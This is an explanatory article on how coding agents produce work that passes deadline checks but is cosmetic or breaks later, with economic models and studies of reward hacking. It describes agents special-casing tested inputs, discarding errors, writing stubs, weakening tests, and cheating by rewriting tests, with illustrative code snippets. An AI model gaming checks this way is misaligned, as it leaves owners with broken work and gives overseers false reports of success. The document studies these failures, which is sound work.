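# Cosmetic and fragile task completion when results are checked only at a deadline

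## What is cosmetic or fragile task completion?

Cosmetic completion is work that looks finished to whoever checks it, although the task remains undone. Fragile completion is work that does the task at the time of the check but stops working under ordinary later use or change. A deadline check is a single evaluation of the result at a fixed time, after which nothing affects the reward of whoever did the work. This encourages both kinds of completion. The problem is an old one, found in contract work and school exams, but much of the recent research concerns coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise software by themselves to carry out a person's request.

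### The nightly report

Most of the definitions in this section use one invented example. A retailer runs a program every night that collects the day's sales from forty shops and sends the managers a report. One Monday the program starts to crash, and the retailer tells a coding agent to stop the crashes by Friday. On Friday a manager will check whether the report has arrived, and nobody plans to check again after that.

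The program fails because a new till in one shop writes the date in an order it cannot read. The agent could make the program accept both orders, but instead it makes the program skip any file that causes an error. Friday's report arrives on time and marked "completed", but the completion is cosmetic because the total leaves out the shop with the new till and covers only the other thirty-nine.

"The task" has to mean what the person setting it wanted, not just the words of the instruction. The agent stopped the crashes, as the retailer asked, but the retailer wanted sales figures. The US standards agency NIST takes the same view of AI models that cheat in evaluations. It says that a solution that goes against the evaluator's intent spoils the measurement, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule.

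Suppose instead that the cause was an expired password for the sales database, and the agent got the report running with a temporary key that lapses on 1 March. All forty shops appear on Friday and every figure is right, but this is fragile completion because the report depends on the temporary key.

Both versions leave other people with expense or effort after the check. In the first, a buyer orders too little stock for the missing shop and an analyst spends a week in April redoing a quarter's totals. In the second, whoever is on duty on 1 March finds that the program has stopped working and that there is no note about the key. Software engineers call part of this burden technical debt, the future work that a quick solution creates while meeting today's requirement. Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, reviewed 104 academic and practitioner sources on AI-assisted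 programming and noted that such problems often cause no immediate failure, so reviewers easily miss them. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2026) traces Southwest Airlines' 2022 breakdown, which cost the company more than $750 million, to technical debt in its crew-scheduling systems, though that debt predates coding agents.

A related term is regression, which is when a change breaks something that used to work. Agents cause many regressions. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests from the histories of real software projects, and the agents completed fewer than 40% of the chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. Hidden errors make regressions worse. If a programmer changes the shops' file format in May and the program can no longer read ten of the files, the skip instruction silently drops ten shops, whereas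 the old program would have crashed and somebody would have noticed.

An agent could plausibly choose the skip instruction. For Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), researchers built more than fifteen applications using the November 2025 versions of five coding agents and tools, and found that the agents repeatedly suppressed errors instead of reporting them. In a journal app, a button meant to summarize the day's entry displayed "Generating…" indefinitely. The code had caught the error and recorded it in a developer's log that ordinary users never open.

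*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) illustrates the pattern with a function that tries to save a record and returns the status "ok" whether or not the save succeeds. Parris ran an automatic scanner for this and similar patterns on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It reported 0.435 serious findings per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, a ratio of 1.8. Parris attributes the difference to training, arguing that models learn to avoid crashes because human raters punish them more than wrong answers. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, and Parris acknowledges that some of the flagged code is deliberate and harmless.

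### What a test on Friday can show

The retailer could replace the manager's glance with an automated test, a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. The agent can see and run visible tests while it works. Graders hide held-out tests from the agent and use them only for the grade.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a set of thirty programming tasks built around this division. One task is to write a database. The visible tests try each kind of query by itself, such as joining two tables or grouping rows, and the held-out tests combine them in a single query, as a real user would. The held-out tests check only behavior that the written specification already requires, so a database that fails them was already faulty when it passed the visible tests.

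An agent that can see the tests can special-case them, which means writing code that gives the right answer for the tested inputs instead of solving the general problem. Suppose the visible test for the nightly report uses two sample files. The agent can write code that recognises those two files and prints the totals the test expects. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the signs of special-casing: code that branches on the names of test files, on sample inputs or on expected strings.

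The special-cased report is already wrong on Friday, and any third file would expose it. This is a coverage gap, a fault present at the deadline that the check does not test for. The program with the temporary key works correctly on Friday and would handle a thousand more sales files correctly. This is a time gap, where the fault arises only after the deadline, so no test of current behaviour would show it.

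The remedies that can work depend on which of the two gaps the grader faces. Better tests can close a coverage gap before anyone awards the grade, but they do nothing about a time gap. For that, the grader needs a delayed check, made some time after the agent hands the work over, or an unannounced check, whose date the agent cannot predict. The grader could instead read the code on Friday for signs of later trouble. A careful reader might spot the key's end date, but could only predict the failure from it.

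Cosmetic work always leaves a coverage gap, because the task is not done at the deadline. Fragile work can leave either kind of gap, and the border between them is less clear than it looks from the two examples. Suppose the program handles forty shops and breaks when a forty-first opens. That is a coverage gap, because a tester who thinks of it can add an imaginary shop on Friday. If the program breaks because a supplier redesigns its own system next year, the gap is of the other kind, because nobody could have written a test for that.

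### Training by reward

Developers train many coding agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from rewards. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the method in three steps. Developers construct a reward signal meant to express satisfaction with the agent, design an algorithm that learns to pick the actions with the highest expected reward, and make sure that solving the task earns more than anything else the agent could do. The nightly report goes wrong at the last step, because if the reward depends on the report arriving, skipping the bad file earns as much as repairing the program.

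In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a training episode as one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out. Under a deadline check, the grade comes at the end of the attempt. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) instead uses "episode" for a period of time, where training does not penalise a model for ignoring consequences of its actions that come after the period. The two can differ in length. If the attempt ended on Friday but the trainers waited until March and fed the outcome back as reward, consequences up to March would count. "Graded period" is a clearer term for the second idea, meaning the span of time whose outcomes can affect the agent's reward. With a fixed time limit, the agent's objective does not go beyond the limit, according to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

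Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what it stands for. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write r* for what people want and r̃ for the score that training uses instead. Reward hacking happens when training moves the model towards outputs with high r̃ and lower r*. In the nightly report, r̃ is 1 if an email arrives, while r* depends on forty correct figures. An agent that earns its reward with cosmetic work is reward hacking. Fragile work counts as reward hacking only if the person wanted the result to last, which people usually do.

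But an agent's training may be over by the time a retailer starts using it, so Friday's grade may not change the model. The agent then relies on what it learned in earlier training episodes.

### Why anyone wants an agent whose task ends

Goals that stop at a deadline appeal to people who worry about much more powerful AI systems, because an agent whose goals don't depend on later events has less reason to influence them. It therefore has less reason to gather money or computing power that would only be useful next year. The Alignment Forum entry *Task goal* defines a task in this sense as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, a limited time and a limited amount of effort. A task-limited agent has only such goals. According to the companion entry *Task AGI*, such an agent might also be safer because it can ask its user questions along the way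 and needs no more power than the job requires.

A deadline does not supply these limits by itself. *Task goal* takes the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice" and supposes it is ordered to fill a cauldron by 1pm. A broomstick that maximises the probability of a full cauldron can never be certain the cauldron is full, so another bucket always raises the probability slightly, and the workshop floods. An order to accept any plan that fills the cauldron at least 90% full with at least 95% probability avoids the endless buckets. But it still doesn't forbid anything after 1pm and, one might add, it doesn't require the cauldron to hold water at 2pm.

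Cohen and colleagues worked out a stricter version mathematically. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent cannot affect the outside world before then, and by then it has received all its reward for the episode, so changing the outside world earns it no more. The algorithm requires far too much computation to run, but the reasoning applies to any agent whose reward really stops at a known point.

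The same indifference extends to whether the work lasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes two advantages of an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. The agent never starts a plan whose benefits come later than that, and a mistake about the far future in the designers' reward function has no immediate effect on safety. For the retailer the second advantage is a defect, because if rewards in March don't affect the agent's choices, they give it no reason to prefer a permanent password to a temporary key. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) acknowledges that short-sighted agents in general leave the user responsible for avoiding long-term harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that naively training agents to be short-sighted might leave them unable to plan far ahead at all.

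### Incentive, habit and mistake

An agent may hide an error because of the deadline, but that explanation treats an incentive, a habit and a mistake as the same thing.

Friday's check gives the skip the same credit as the repair, and the skip takes less work. The grading rule therefore creates an incentive to skip, which would exist even if no agent had ever acted on it.

A habit is a property of the trained model, and it can persist after the rule that produced it is gone. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence. It uses a small arithmetic puzzle in which a model can either find the answer or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Of eight models trained by reward on the puzzle, only two learned to cheat, though all eight had the same incentive. In a second experiment, the researchers first trained models on about 15,600 worked solutions from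 a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Several models that had been honest then learned to cheat during training by reward, one of them in 96% of its final answers. When the researchers removed the bad examples and kept the same grading rule, that model hardly cheated at all. The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems, where the share of the model's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% before the contaminated training to 38% after it. There, the model cheated by copying expected answers into the code. These were small models and a toy puzzle, so the percentages mean little for the agents companies use now, but the distinction between incentive and habit still applies.

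An ordinary mistake needs neither. The agent may have thought the odd file was corrupted and that skipping it was right. The failures in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* look largely like ordinary mistakes. The agent does not notice an error, builds on it, and can barely tell correct work from incorrect work when asked to review it.

The three can look identical from outside, and researchers disagree about what a shortfall on the held-out tests shows. Zhao and colleagues count any shortfall as reward hacking, because an honest implementation would pass both sets of tests. Khalifa and colleagues reject that inference, because plain errors and incomplete solutions produce the same shortfall; they had a second model look for copied answers before they called anything cheating. Khalifa and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a shortfall shows that the work is faulty, which is what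 the user most needs to know, but not why. The Alignment Forum post *Why do models task game* investigates the causes in a range of models. Actions that only superficially complete a task might reflect a real motive, a crude rule of thumb or a failed attempt to help.

The right fix depends on the cause. Moving the check from Friday to April changes the incentive, but a model that already has the habit will keep it until the developers retrain it. Moving the check also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, though it may reveal them.

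## Why does a single check at a deadline reward work that fails later?

A small calculation shows how far an agent's reward under a deadline check can differ from the work's value to its owner. Economists developed the theory behind it before coding agents existed, first applying it to managers, builders and programmers.

### The agent's sum and the owner's sum

Suppose there are several ways to repair the retailer's nightly report. Each takes some number of hours, h, and has some chance, p, of passing on Friday. Passing earns the agent a reward, B, and every hour of work costs it k. The agent does best with the method that gives the highest value of

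B·p − k·h

For a hired programmer, k is the value of an hour spent on something else. For a coding agent in training, k might be a penalty the developers apply to long answers.

The retailer's sum looks different. A working report is worth v points a week for n weeks, and a repair that passed has a chance f of breaking for good in each of those weeks. If a repair that fails on Friday is worth nothing, the retailer can expect

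v·p·[(1 − f) + (1 − f)² + … + (1 − f)ⁿ]

The agent's sum does not include the weekly failure rate, f, so making the report last longer earns the agent nothing unless it also makes the report quicker to repair or more likely to pass.

In this example, the agent now chooses between a durable fix and a patch that relies on a file layout the till supplier often changes. The patch is slightly more likely to pass because it changes less code, so less can go wrong before Friday. All the numbers are invented.

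| | Durable fix | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 8 | 2 |
| Chance of passing on Friday | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance of breaking in each later week | 0.5% | 10% |
| Agent's score, with B = 100 and k = 2 | 90 − 16 = 74 | 95 − 4 = 91 |
| Owner's expected value, at 10 points a week for 26 weeks | about 219 | about 80 |

The agent gains 17 points by choosing the patch, while the retailer loses about 139. After 26 weeks, 88% of the fixes that passed would still work, compared with 6% of the patches.

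If the retailer also lost 2 points for each hour the agent worked, the patch would be the better choice for a report it needed for five weeks or less. But the agent picks the patch no matter how long the retailer needs the report.

A bigger reward widens the patch's lead here. With B at 1,000, the fix scores 884 and the patch 946, so the gap grows from 17 points to 62. Raising the reward helps only when the durable method is more likely to pass than the patch. If the fix passed 99% of the time, for example, the agent would prefer it once B exceeded 300.

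### When the incentive disappears

The incentive to do fragile work disappears when the durable method is also the easiest way to pass. Sometimes the proper repair takes one line and the workaround takes twenty. A fix that took one hour and passed as often as the patch would score 93, and the agent would choose it even if it placed no value on what happened in the following weeks.

The patch's advantage also vanishes if the check measures durability. The fix scores 74, so the patch scores less once its chance of passing drops below 0.78. A grader could lower the chance that far by catching one in five of the patches that would otherwise have passed, without failing any sound fixes. The check can therefore be far from perfect, though how well anyone can spot fragile code on the day is a separate question. Checking again in later weeks is another way to bring f into the agent's sum.

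### Paying for one task out of several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task leaves less for the others. The employer can pay a fixed wage, a commission on measured performance, or both. Unusually for such models, the worker doesn't dislike all work and will do a moderate amount for the fixed wage alone.

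One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is a home renovation. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job done without it is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on detail, so the builder stops attending to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. A builder on a fixed wage has no reason to favour either task and is willing to split the hours as the homeowner asks.

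Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who produces output today and looks after an asset whose value nobody can measure, such as customers' goodwill. If the employer owns the asset and needs both kinds of work, the best contract again pays a fixed wage. If the worker owns the asset, strong rewards for output can make sense, because the worker bears the loss from neglecting it. They point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. A company's code is this kind of asset. A coding agent under a deadline check is like an employee who earns commission while looking after the employer's asset, and in their model the employer would do better to pay that employee a fixed wage.

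They also mention a close human equivalent of special-casing. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students the answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

The advice to pay a fixed wage doesn't transfer to reinforcement learning, because a model that receives the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from it. The result also depends on the tasks competing for attention. In a more general version of the model, the best commission on the measured task moves with

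B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the worker's cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. The commission should be lower when the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive) and higher when doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). For example, if a programmer finds that tidy code is easier to get through the tests, a reward for passing also encourages durable work.

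Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI agents. In their model, a piece of work has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the agent has limited effort to divide among them all. The agent gives each covered quality a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w and each uncovered quality a weight of (1 − λ)w. Here w is how much the designer values the quality, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's own aims, drives the agent. They prove that the agent puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than the designer would want.

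The sum B·p − k·h describes the extreme case in which λ is 1 and the later weeks carry no weight. In the worked example, even an agent that counted the retailer's later benefit at only an eighth of its value would choose the fix, scoring it at about 101.4 and the patch at about 101.0. Wang and Huang's theorem shows that, under its assumptions, some neglect is unavoidable at every λ above zero, though it may be very small. The results differ because their agent can shift effort in tiny amounts, whereas the agent in the example must choose either the fix or the patch.

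They go further and argue that a single overall score can steer an agent along only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. This seems wrong. If one score rose with every quality in the proportions the designer wanted, an agent maximising it would do what the designer wanted. What makes a score rise matters more than how many scores there are, and Friday's pass mark doesn't rise when the weekly failure rate falls.

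### Why expecting the patch doesn't prevent it

Even if a retailer understands all this and values on-time work on the assumption that it is fragile, that may change nothing, as Stein (1989) shows in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. Stein was answering economists who thought that managers couldn't gain by inflating current profits, because investors would see through it.

In Stein's model, a company's managers can secretly "borrow" from next period's earnings, for example by cutting back on the attention they give to clients. Borrowing b adds b to earnings now and takes c(b) from earnings next period, and each additional unit costs more than the one before. Investors see only reported earnings and use them to forecast the company's future. Managers sell a fraction π of their shares at today's price and keep the rest. They go on borrowing until

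c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] · [1 + π·α/r]

The left side is the next-period cost of the last unit borrowed, r is the discount rate, and α is how strongly investors' forecasts respond to the latest earnings. Managers who sell no shares stop borrowing when the cost reaches 1 + r, which is the efficient point. If the discount rate is 10%, α is 0.5 and managers sell a tenth of their shares, the right side is 1.83, so they will give up as much as 1.83 next year to show 1 more today.

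Investors in the model work out how much borrowing to expect and subtract it, so the managers fool nobody. The managers still borrow because investors can't see who has borrowed, so they would make the same deduction from an honest manager's earnings and undervalue the company. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. In the same way, a retailer who gives less credit for all on-time repairs also gives less credit for the durable ones, and the agent still does better with the patch.

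Stein's managers keep some shares. As π approaches 1, they sell nearly all of them and lose their stake in next year, so the right side of the equation grows without limit. An agent whose work is checked only at a deadline has no stake in later results to begin with.

The model also suggests that managers will spare investments outsiders can easily see, such as a new factory, and cut those that look like ordinary running costs. They have less reason to do this at start-ups, where investors can infer little about the company's prospects from its current earnings. Similarly, an agent gains more by inflating a single result when the grader infers more from it.

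### Deadlines and shortcuts in software

*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) applies this kind of reasoning to programmers. *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (INFORMS, 2001) recounts one of Austin's cases. A team installing software in a new factory was running late and took a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, but not until the team's role was less obvious. The team met its deadline, but the software failed a few months later, as expected, and the shutdown cost more than a delayed installation would have.

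Austin's model has two developers who report to the same manager. Each faces an unrealistic deadline with probability p and doesn't know whether the other does. A developer with an unrealistic deadline can deliver good work late or take a shortcut that the manager cannot detect. A developer who is late while the other is on time incurs a career penalty, C. If only one developer takes a shortcut, both incur a smaller penalty, Q₁, because they care about quality and the company's reputation. If both take shortcuts, the penalty is Q₂, which lies between Q₁ and C.

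A developer who expects the other to be honest loses C by reporting a delay only if the other has a realistic deadline. The expected loss is therefore (1 − p)·C, where p is the probability that a deadline is unrealistic. Taking a shortcut means losing Q₁, so honesty is the better choice once p exceeds 1 − Q₁/C. Austin concluded that more unrealistic deadlines lead to more shortcuts below that value, but that above it shortcuts should stop, because so many people are late that lateness no longer looks bad. Adding slack to deadlines, the usual remedy, therefore doesn't always protect quality, and Austin advised managers to set aggressive deadlines and plan with separate, more generous estimates.

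A weakness of the prediction is that taking shortcuts remains stable at every value of p, because a developer who expects the other to take shortcuts does better by taking them too. Above the critical value of p, honesty is also stable and leaves both developers better off, but they still have to trust each other to choose it.

Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, tested the model on German students, with penalties that put the critical value at 0.5. In the first experiment, 48 students made the choice on paper, for money, over 48 rounds. When their deadline was unrealistic, they chose quality 25% of the time at p = 0.4, 58% at 0.6, 56% at 0.75 and 79% at 0.9. In the second experiment, 124 students did short web-page tasks, and the share choosing quality rose from 43% at p = 0.4 to 60% at 0.9. Basten and colleagues conclude that the results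 partly support Austin, but that the critical value is higher than the theory predicts.

The second experiment gives Austin's advice less support than that. An employer cares about the number of shortcuts per task, and unrealistic deadlines are more common when p is high. Based on the counts Basten and colleagues report, students took shortcuts in 26% of all tasks at p = 0.4 and in 36% at p = 0.9. In the first experiment, however, the share fell from 30% to 19%. Evidence outside this model also points against tight deadlines. *Time pressure in software engineering*, a systematic review, found that most high-quality studies report higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure.

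A check that gives zero for unfinished work has the same effect on coding agents as Austin's career penalty, even though agents have no careers to protect and one agent's lateness needn't embarrass another. An agent that reports on Friday that the proper fix needs another day earns no more than one that has done nothing. Austin's more useful lesson for agents is that honest reports of delay are more likely when the penalty for them is smaller, and a grader can reduce that penalty directly, without setting impossible deadlines.

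### Rewards after the time limit

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* writes an agent's return, meaning the sum of its future rewards from time t until the episode ends at time T, as

Rₜ₊₁ + γ·Rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹·R_T

R is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The sum stops at R_T. If the retailer's ten points a week arrived as rewards after Friday, they would fall outside the sum, and so would any penalty for a crash in March.

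The paper illustrates the problem with a small game. The agent starts in a safe place where it earns nothing. At any step it can jump, which earns 1 point but lands it in a trap that costs 1 point at every step from then on. The best strategy is to jump at the last step, which earns the point without any penalty before the limit. Ten steps later the total would be −9, but penalties after the limit don't count toward the agent's score.

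The researchers saw something similar in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. They trained two versions with a limit of 300 steps, but gave only one of them the time remaining as an input. That version learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining extra distance in what the researchers call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. The other version did not learn the dive. These were small simulated tasks from 2017, but they show that a time limit and information about the time remaining were enough to produce fragile completion. A coding agent hardly needs that information, since it usually decides when to hand in its work.

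When the time limit is only a convenience of training, the training method can add an estimate of the final state's value, so that a robot in mid-fall gets a low value and a robot in mid-stride gets a high one. With this change, robots trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. But the estimate has to be reliable. A hopping robot passes through much the same postures in the middle of an episode as at the end, so the robot can learn during training what follows each of them. An agent whose episodes all finish within a week never sees a temporary key expire in March, so it has no data from which to learn the key's true value.

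### Selection without intention

Training can produce this behaviour even if the agent never weighs the patch against the fix and knowingly picks the worse one. Suppose a model patches in one of every ten attempts, for whatever reason, and makes durable fixes in the rest. With the scores from the worked example, its average is 75.7. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average and make better-than-average behaviour more likely. Since patches score 91 and fixes score 74, patches become more common with each round and eventually replace the fixes.

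The update uses only the actions and the score, so it has the same effect whether the model planned to cut a corner, copied a habit from human code or mistook the patch for a proper repair. Economists make a similar point when they describe people as acting "as if" they were maximising something. Wang and Huang explicitly rely on this reasoning and require only that the agent's behaviour fits the formula.

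The Alignment Forum post *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* develops this idea by describing a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the model does. It argues that training strengthens whichever patterns lead to reward. Some patterns resemble goals, and others are rote rules, such as closing every bracket. In the post's example, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests, some of which are wrong. A pattern that makes the agent aim only for correct code then earns less reward than one that also satisfies the faulty tests. A commenter on the post notes that training can select against slow patterns only if slowness lowers reward, and a reply agrees that a length penalty has this effect. The k in the agent's sum comes from such a penalty. Without it, the patch in the worked example would still win, 95 to 90, but a patch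 and a fix with equal chances of passing would tie.

According to the post, a bundle of narrow habits can earn a model as much reward as a general desire for reward if training uses only a few kinds of test. More varied training favours general motives, because a narrow habit doesn't help on an unfamiliar task. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that motives which look identical in training can lead to very different behaviour once people start using the model. It also acknowledges that the theory leaves out how a model's own reflection might change its motives.

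If a model never writes a patch during training, rewards can't strengthen that behavior, however large they are. This may be why some models in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiment learned to cheat only after they had seen examples of it.

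## How does code pass its tests and then break?

Code that passes its tests usually fails later in one of a few familiar ways. Special-casing is the easiest of these to see in a short function.

### Five tests and a sixth date

Suppose the retailer plans to fit new tills in all forty shops on 1 June. The old tills write dates with the day first, and the new ones put the month first. The first line of every sales file gives the order as DMY or MDY. In April, the retailer asks a coding agent to make the report program read both formats, and supplies five visible tests.

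| Date in the file | Order | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14/03/2026 | DMY | 14 March 2026 |
| 25/12/2025 | DMY | 25 December 2025 |
| 01/02/2026 | DMY | 1 February 2026 |
| 03/14/2026 | MDY | 14 March 2026 |
| 12/25/2025 | MDY | 25 December 2025 |

The agent writes this function:

```python
def read_date(text, order):
    if text in ("03/14/2026", "12/25/2025"):
        month, day, year = text.split("/")
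    else:
        day, month, year = text.split("/")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

The function recognises the two month-first dates from the tests and reads every other date as day-first, so it passes all five tests. It would fail a sixth test with 06/01/2026 in the order MDY, because it would return 6 January instead of 1 June. The general solution replaces the second line with `if order == "MDY":`. Here the general line is as short as the special case, but special-casing usually saves the agent the work of finding a general rule.

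The fault is a coverage gap, and in April the repair would take one line. On 1 June the new tills start sending month-first dates, and the program files that day's sales under 6 January. It files the next day's under 6 February and continues in this way, getting only 6 June right, until it crashes on 13 June because there is no thirteenth month. By then it has put 440 files, from eleven days and forty shops, under the wrong dates. The repair is still one line, but somebody also has to move the misfiled sales and correct the figures for five earlier months.

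An agent can also cheat a test without recognising its inputs. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to save compressed snapshots of a running program. The test checked only that one snapshot was smaller than another. When it wasn't, the agent's code cut bytes off the end until it was, which left a file that nobody could decompress. No one would discover this until they tried to restore a snapshot. Yao and colleagues found faults in about a third of the passing solutions they audited, though most of those faults may be less blatant than this one.

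### Six other ways to pass

The table lists special-casing and six other forms, with the event that exposes each one.

| Form | What exposes it | Who pays | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing tested inputs | A new input | People who use the results | Coverage |
| Catching and discarding an error | A damaged file or lost connection | People who rely on the incomplete result | Coverage |
| Leaving a stub | A case where the made-up value is wrong | Users, and whoever writes the missing code | Coverage |
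| Retrying or waiting longer | Heavier load | Whoever runs the overloaded system | Usually coverage |
| Hard-coding a date, path or version | A new year, a new server or a withdrawn version | Whoever is on duty that day | Coverage for dates and paths, often time for versions |
| Copying logic | The next feature that changes one copy | The next programmer or agent | Time |
| Weakening or skipping a test | The next change that breaks what the test protected | The next programmer or agent | Coverage if the code is already wrong, otherwise time |

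The skip instruction in the nightly report is an example of a discarded error:

```python
for path in sales_files:
    try:
        total += read_sales(path)
    except Exception:
        pass
```

Here `pass` makes the program do nothing when it can't read a file, whatever the reason. A tester could expose this by supplying a damaged file and checking whether the program reports it. Such tests are rare for agents' code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined code that agents had added to software projects and found that tests never ran 81% of the Python lines in error-handling blocks like this one. Tests also missed 63% of ordinary Python assignments, so the thin testing wasn't limited to error handling. The gap was wider in Java, where tests missed 86% of error-handling lines and 16% of ordinary assignments, but the error-handling figure is based on only 43 lines.

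A stub is a placeholder for code that nobody has written yet. This one should look up the exchange rate for the day:

```python
def pounds_to_euros(amount, day):
    return amount * 1.15
```

Code with the rate fixed at 1.15 passes a test that uses a day when the rate was 1.15, or a test that only checks for a positive answer. A tester could catch it by choosing a day with a different rate. Tests that agents write themselves may not help, because an agent can write both a stub and a test that the stub passes. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) measured how many agent-written tests still passed after a stub replaced the function under test. The share was lowest in Python, higher in C++ and highest in Rust, even though the agents' tests were more thorough overall than those written by people.

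A retry or a longer timeout can hide the cause of a failure. Suppose the sales database has become slow because it lacks an index, a structure that saves it from reading every row. The agent leaves the database alone and makes the program more patient:

```python
def fetch_sales(shop):
    for attempt in range(5):
        try:
            return query_database(shop, timeout=120)
        except TimeoutError:
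            time.sleep(10)
```

On Friday each query takes 40 seconds and the report arrives. On a busy night in December, queries take longer than 120 seconds, so the program can spend 650 seconds on each shop and more than seven hours on all forty. It also sends the overloaded database up to five requests where it used to send one. After the fifth failure, the function returns nothing and reports no error. Retries are even riskier when the program writes data, because if the first attempt succeeded but the reply came late, the second may record the same sale twice. Parris includes a check for such retries in the AIRA scanner. A tester could simulate December's load on Friday, so this kind of failure is usually a coverage gap.

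Hard-coding means writing a particular value into the program where it should look the value up or let someone change it:

```python
YEAR = 2026
RATES_FILE = "/home/agent/rates.csv"
TILL_LIBRARY_VERSION = "2.4.1"
```

The year becomes wrong on New Year's Day, and the path fails when the retailer moves the program to a server without that folder. A tester could expose both problems on Friday by setting the clock forward and running the program on a second machine. A failure that appears later therefore doesn't always involve a time gap, because a tester can sometimes set the date like any other input. But the program also needs version 2.4.1 of the library, and it will stop working when the supplier withdraws that version. If the supplier makes that decision next year, no test on Friday could reveal it. Tying a program to one library version is normally good practice because it prevents unexpected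 updates, but somebody has to remember to move to a newer version.

Some of these failures come with a warning. Library maintainers often mark a function as deprecated, meaning they advise against using it and may later remove it. Ehsani and colleagues describe an experiment with seven language models and 28,125 prompts in which every model suggested deprecated functions. Code that calls one can pass every test until the maintainers remove the function.

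Tests can also keep passing after a dependency changes. Programmers often test with a mock, a stand-in for another component, such as a fake till library that always returns the same sales. If the real library changes and nobody updates the mock, the tests still pass but the program fails. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks in 36% of the sets of changes that touched tests, compared with 26% for other contributors. The agents' tests therefore depend more often on someone keeping mocks up to date, though mocks are a standard tool and the difference doesn't show that the agents' tests were worse.

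Copied logic may be correct at the deadline and still cause a failure later. Suppose an agent building a stock-ordering program copies in a working version of `read_date` instead of having both programs share one. In August, new shops open with tills that put the year first, and a programmer updates the copy in the report program but doesn't know about the one in the ordering program, which then fails. No test of Friday's behaviour would distinguish two copies from one shared function, though a reader could spot the duplication. Parris leaves it to human reviewers to check for copies that drift apart. Ehsani and colleagues cite an analysis by the company GitClear of 211 million lines of code from 2020 to 2024, in which copying overtook the reuse of existing code for the first time. AI assistants spread during those years, but we can't tell from an industry-wide trend how much of the copying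 they caused.

An agent that can edit the tests has a more direct option:

```python
assert total == 48213.50   # before
assert total > 0           # after
```

The new line accepts any positive total, including one that leaves out a shop. If the total is already wrong, the edit hides the fault, and if it is right, the test will no longer catch a later regression. Held-out tests protect the grade from such edits, but they don't restore the project's own tests, which later programmers rely on.

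### Program repair before language models

The same problem arose in earlier software that had no understanding of the code it changed. GenProg, an automatic repair tool, takes a faulty program and a set of tests, then deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the program. It scores each altered version by the tests it passes, and keeps changing and recombining versions until one passes them all or time runs out. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software.

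Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked those repairs and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55 defects counted as repaired, no reported patch gave the right output even on the inputs GenProg had used to accept it. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, an image library, 73 checked only that the program signalled a normal exit, not that it produced the right image. The test system for the programming language PHP ran its own checking script on the patched version of PHP, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

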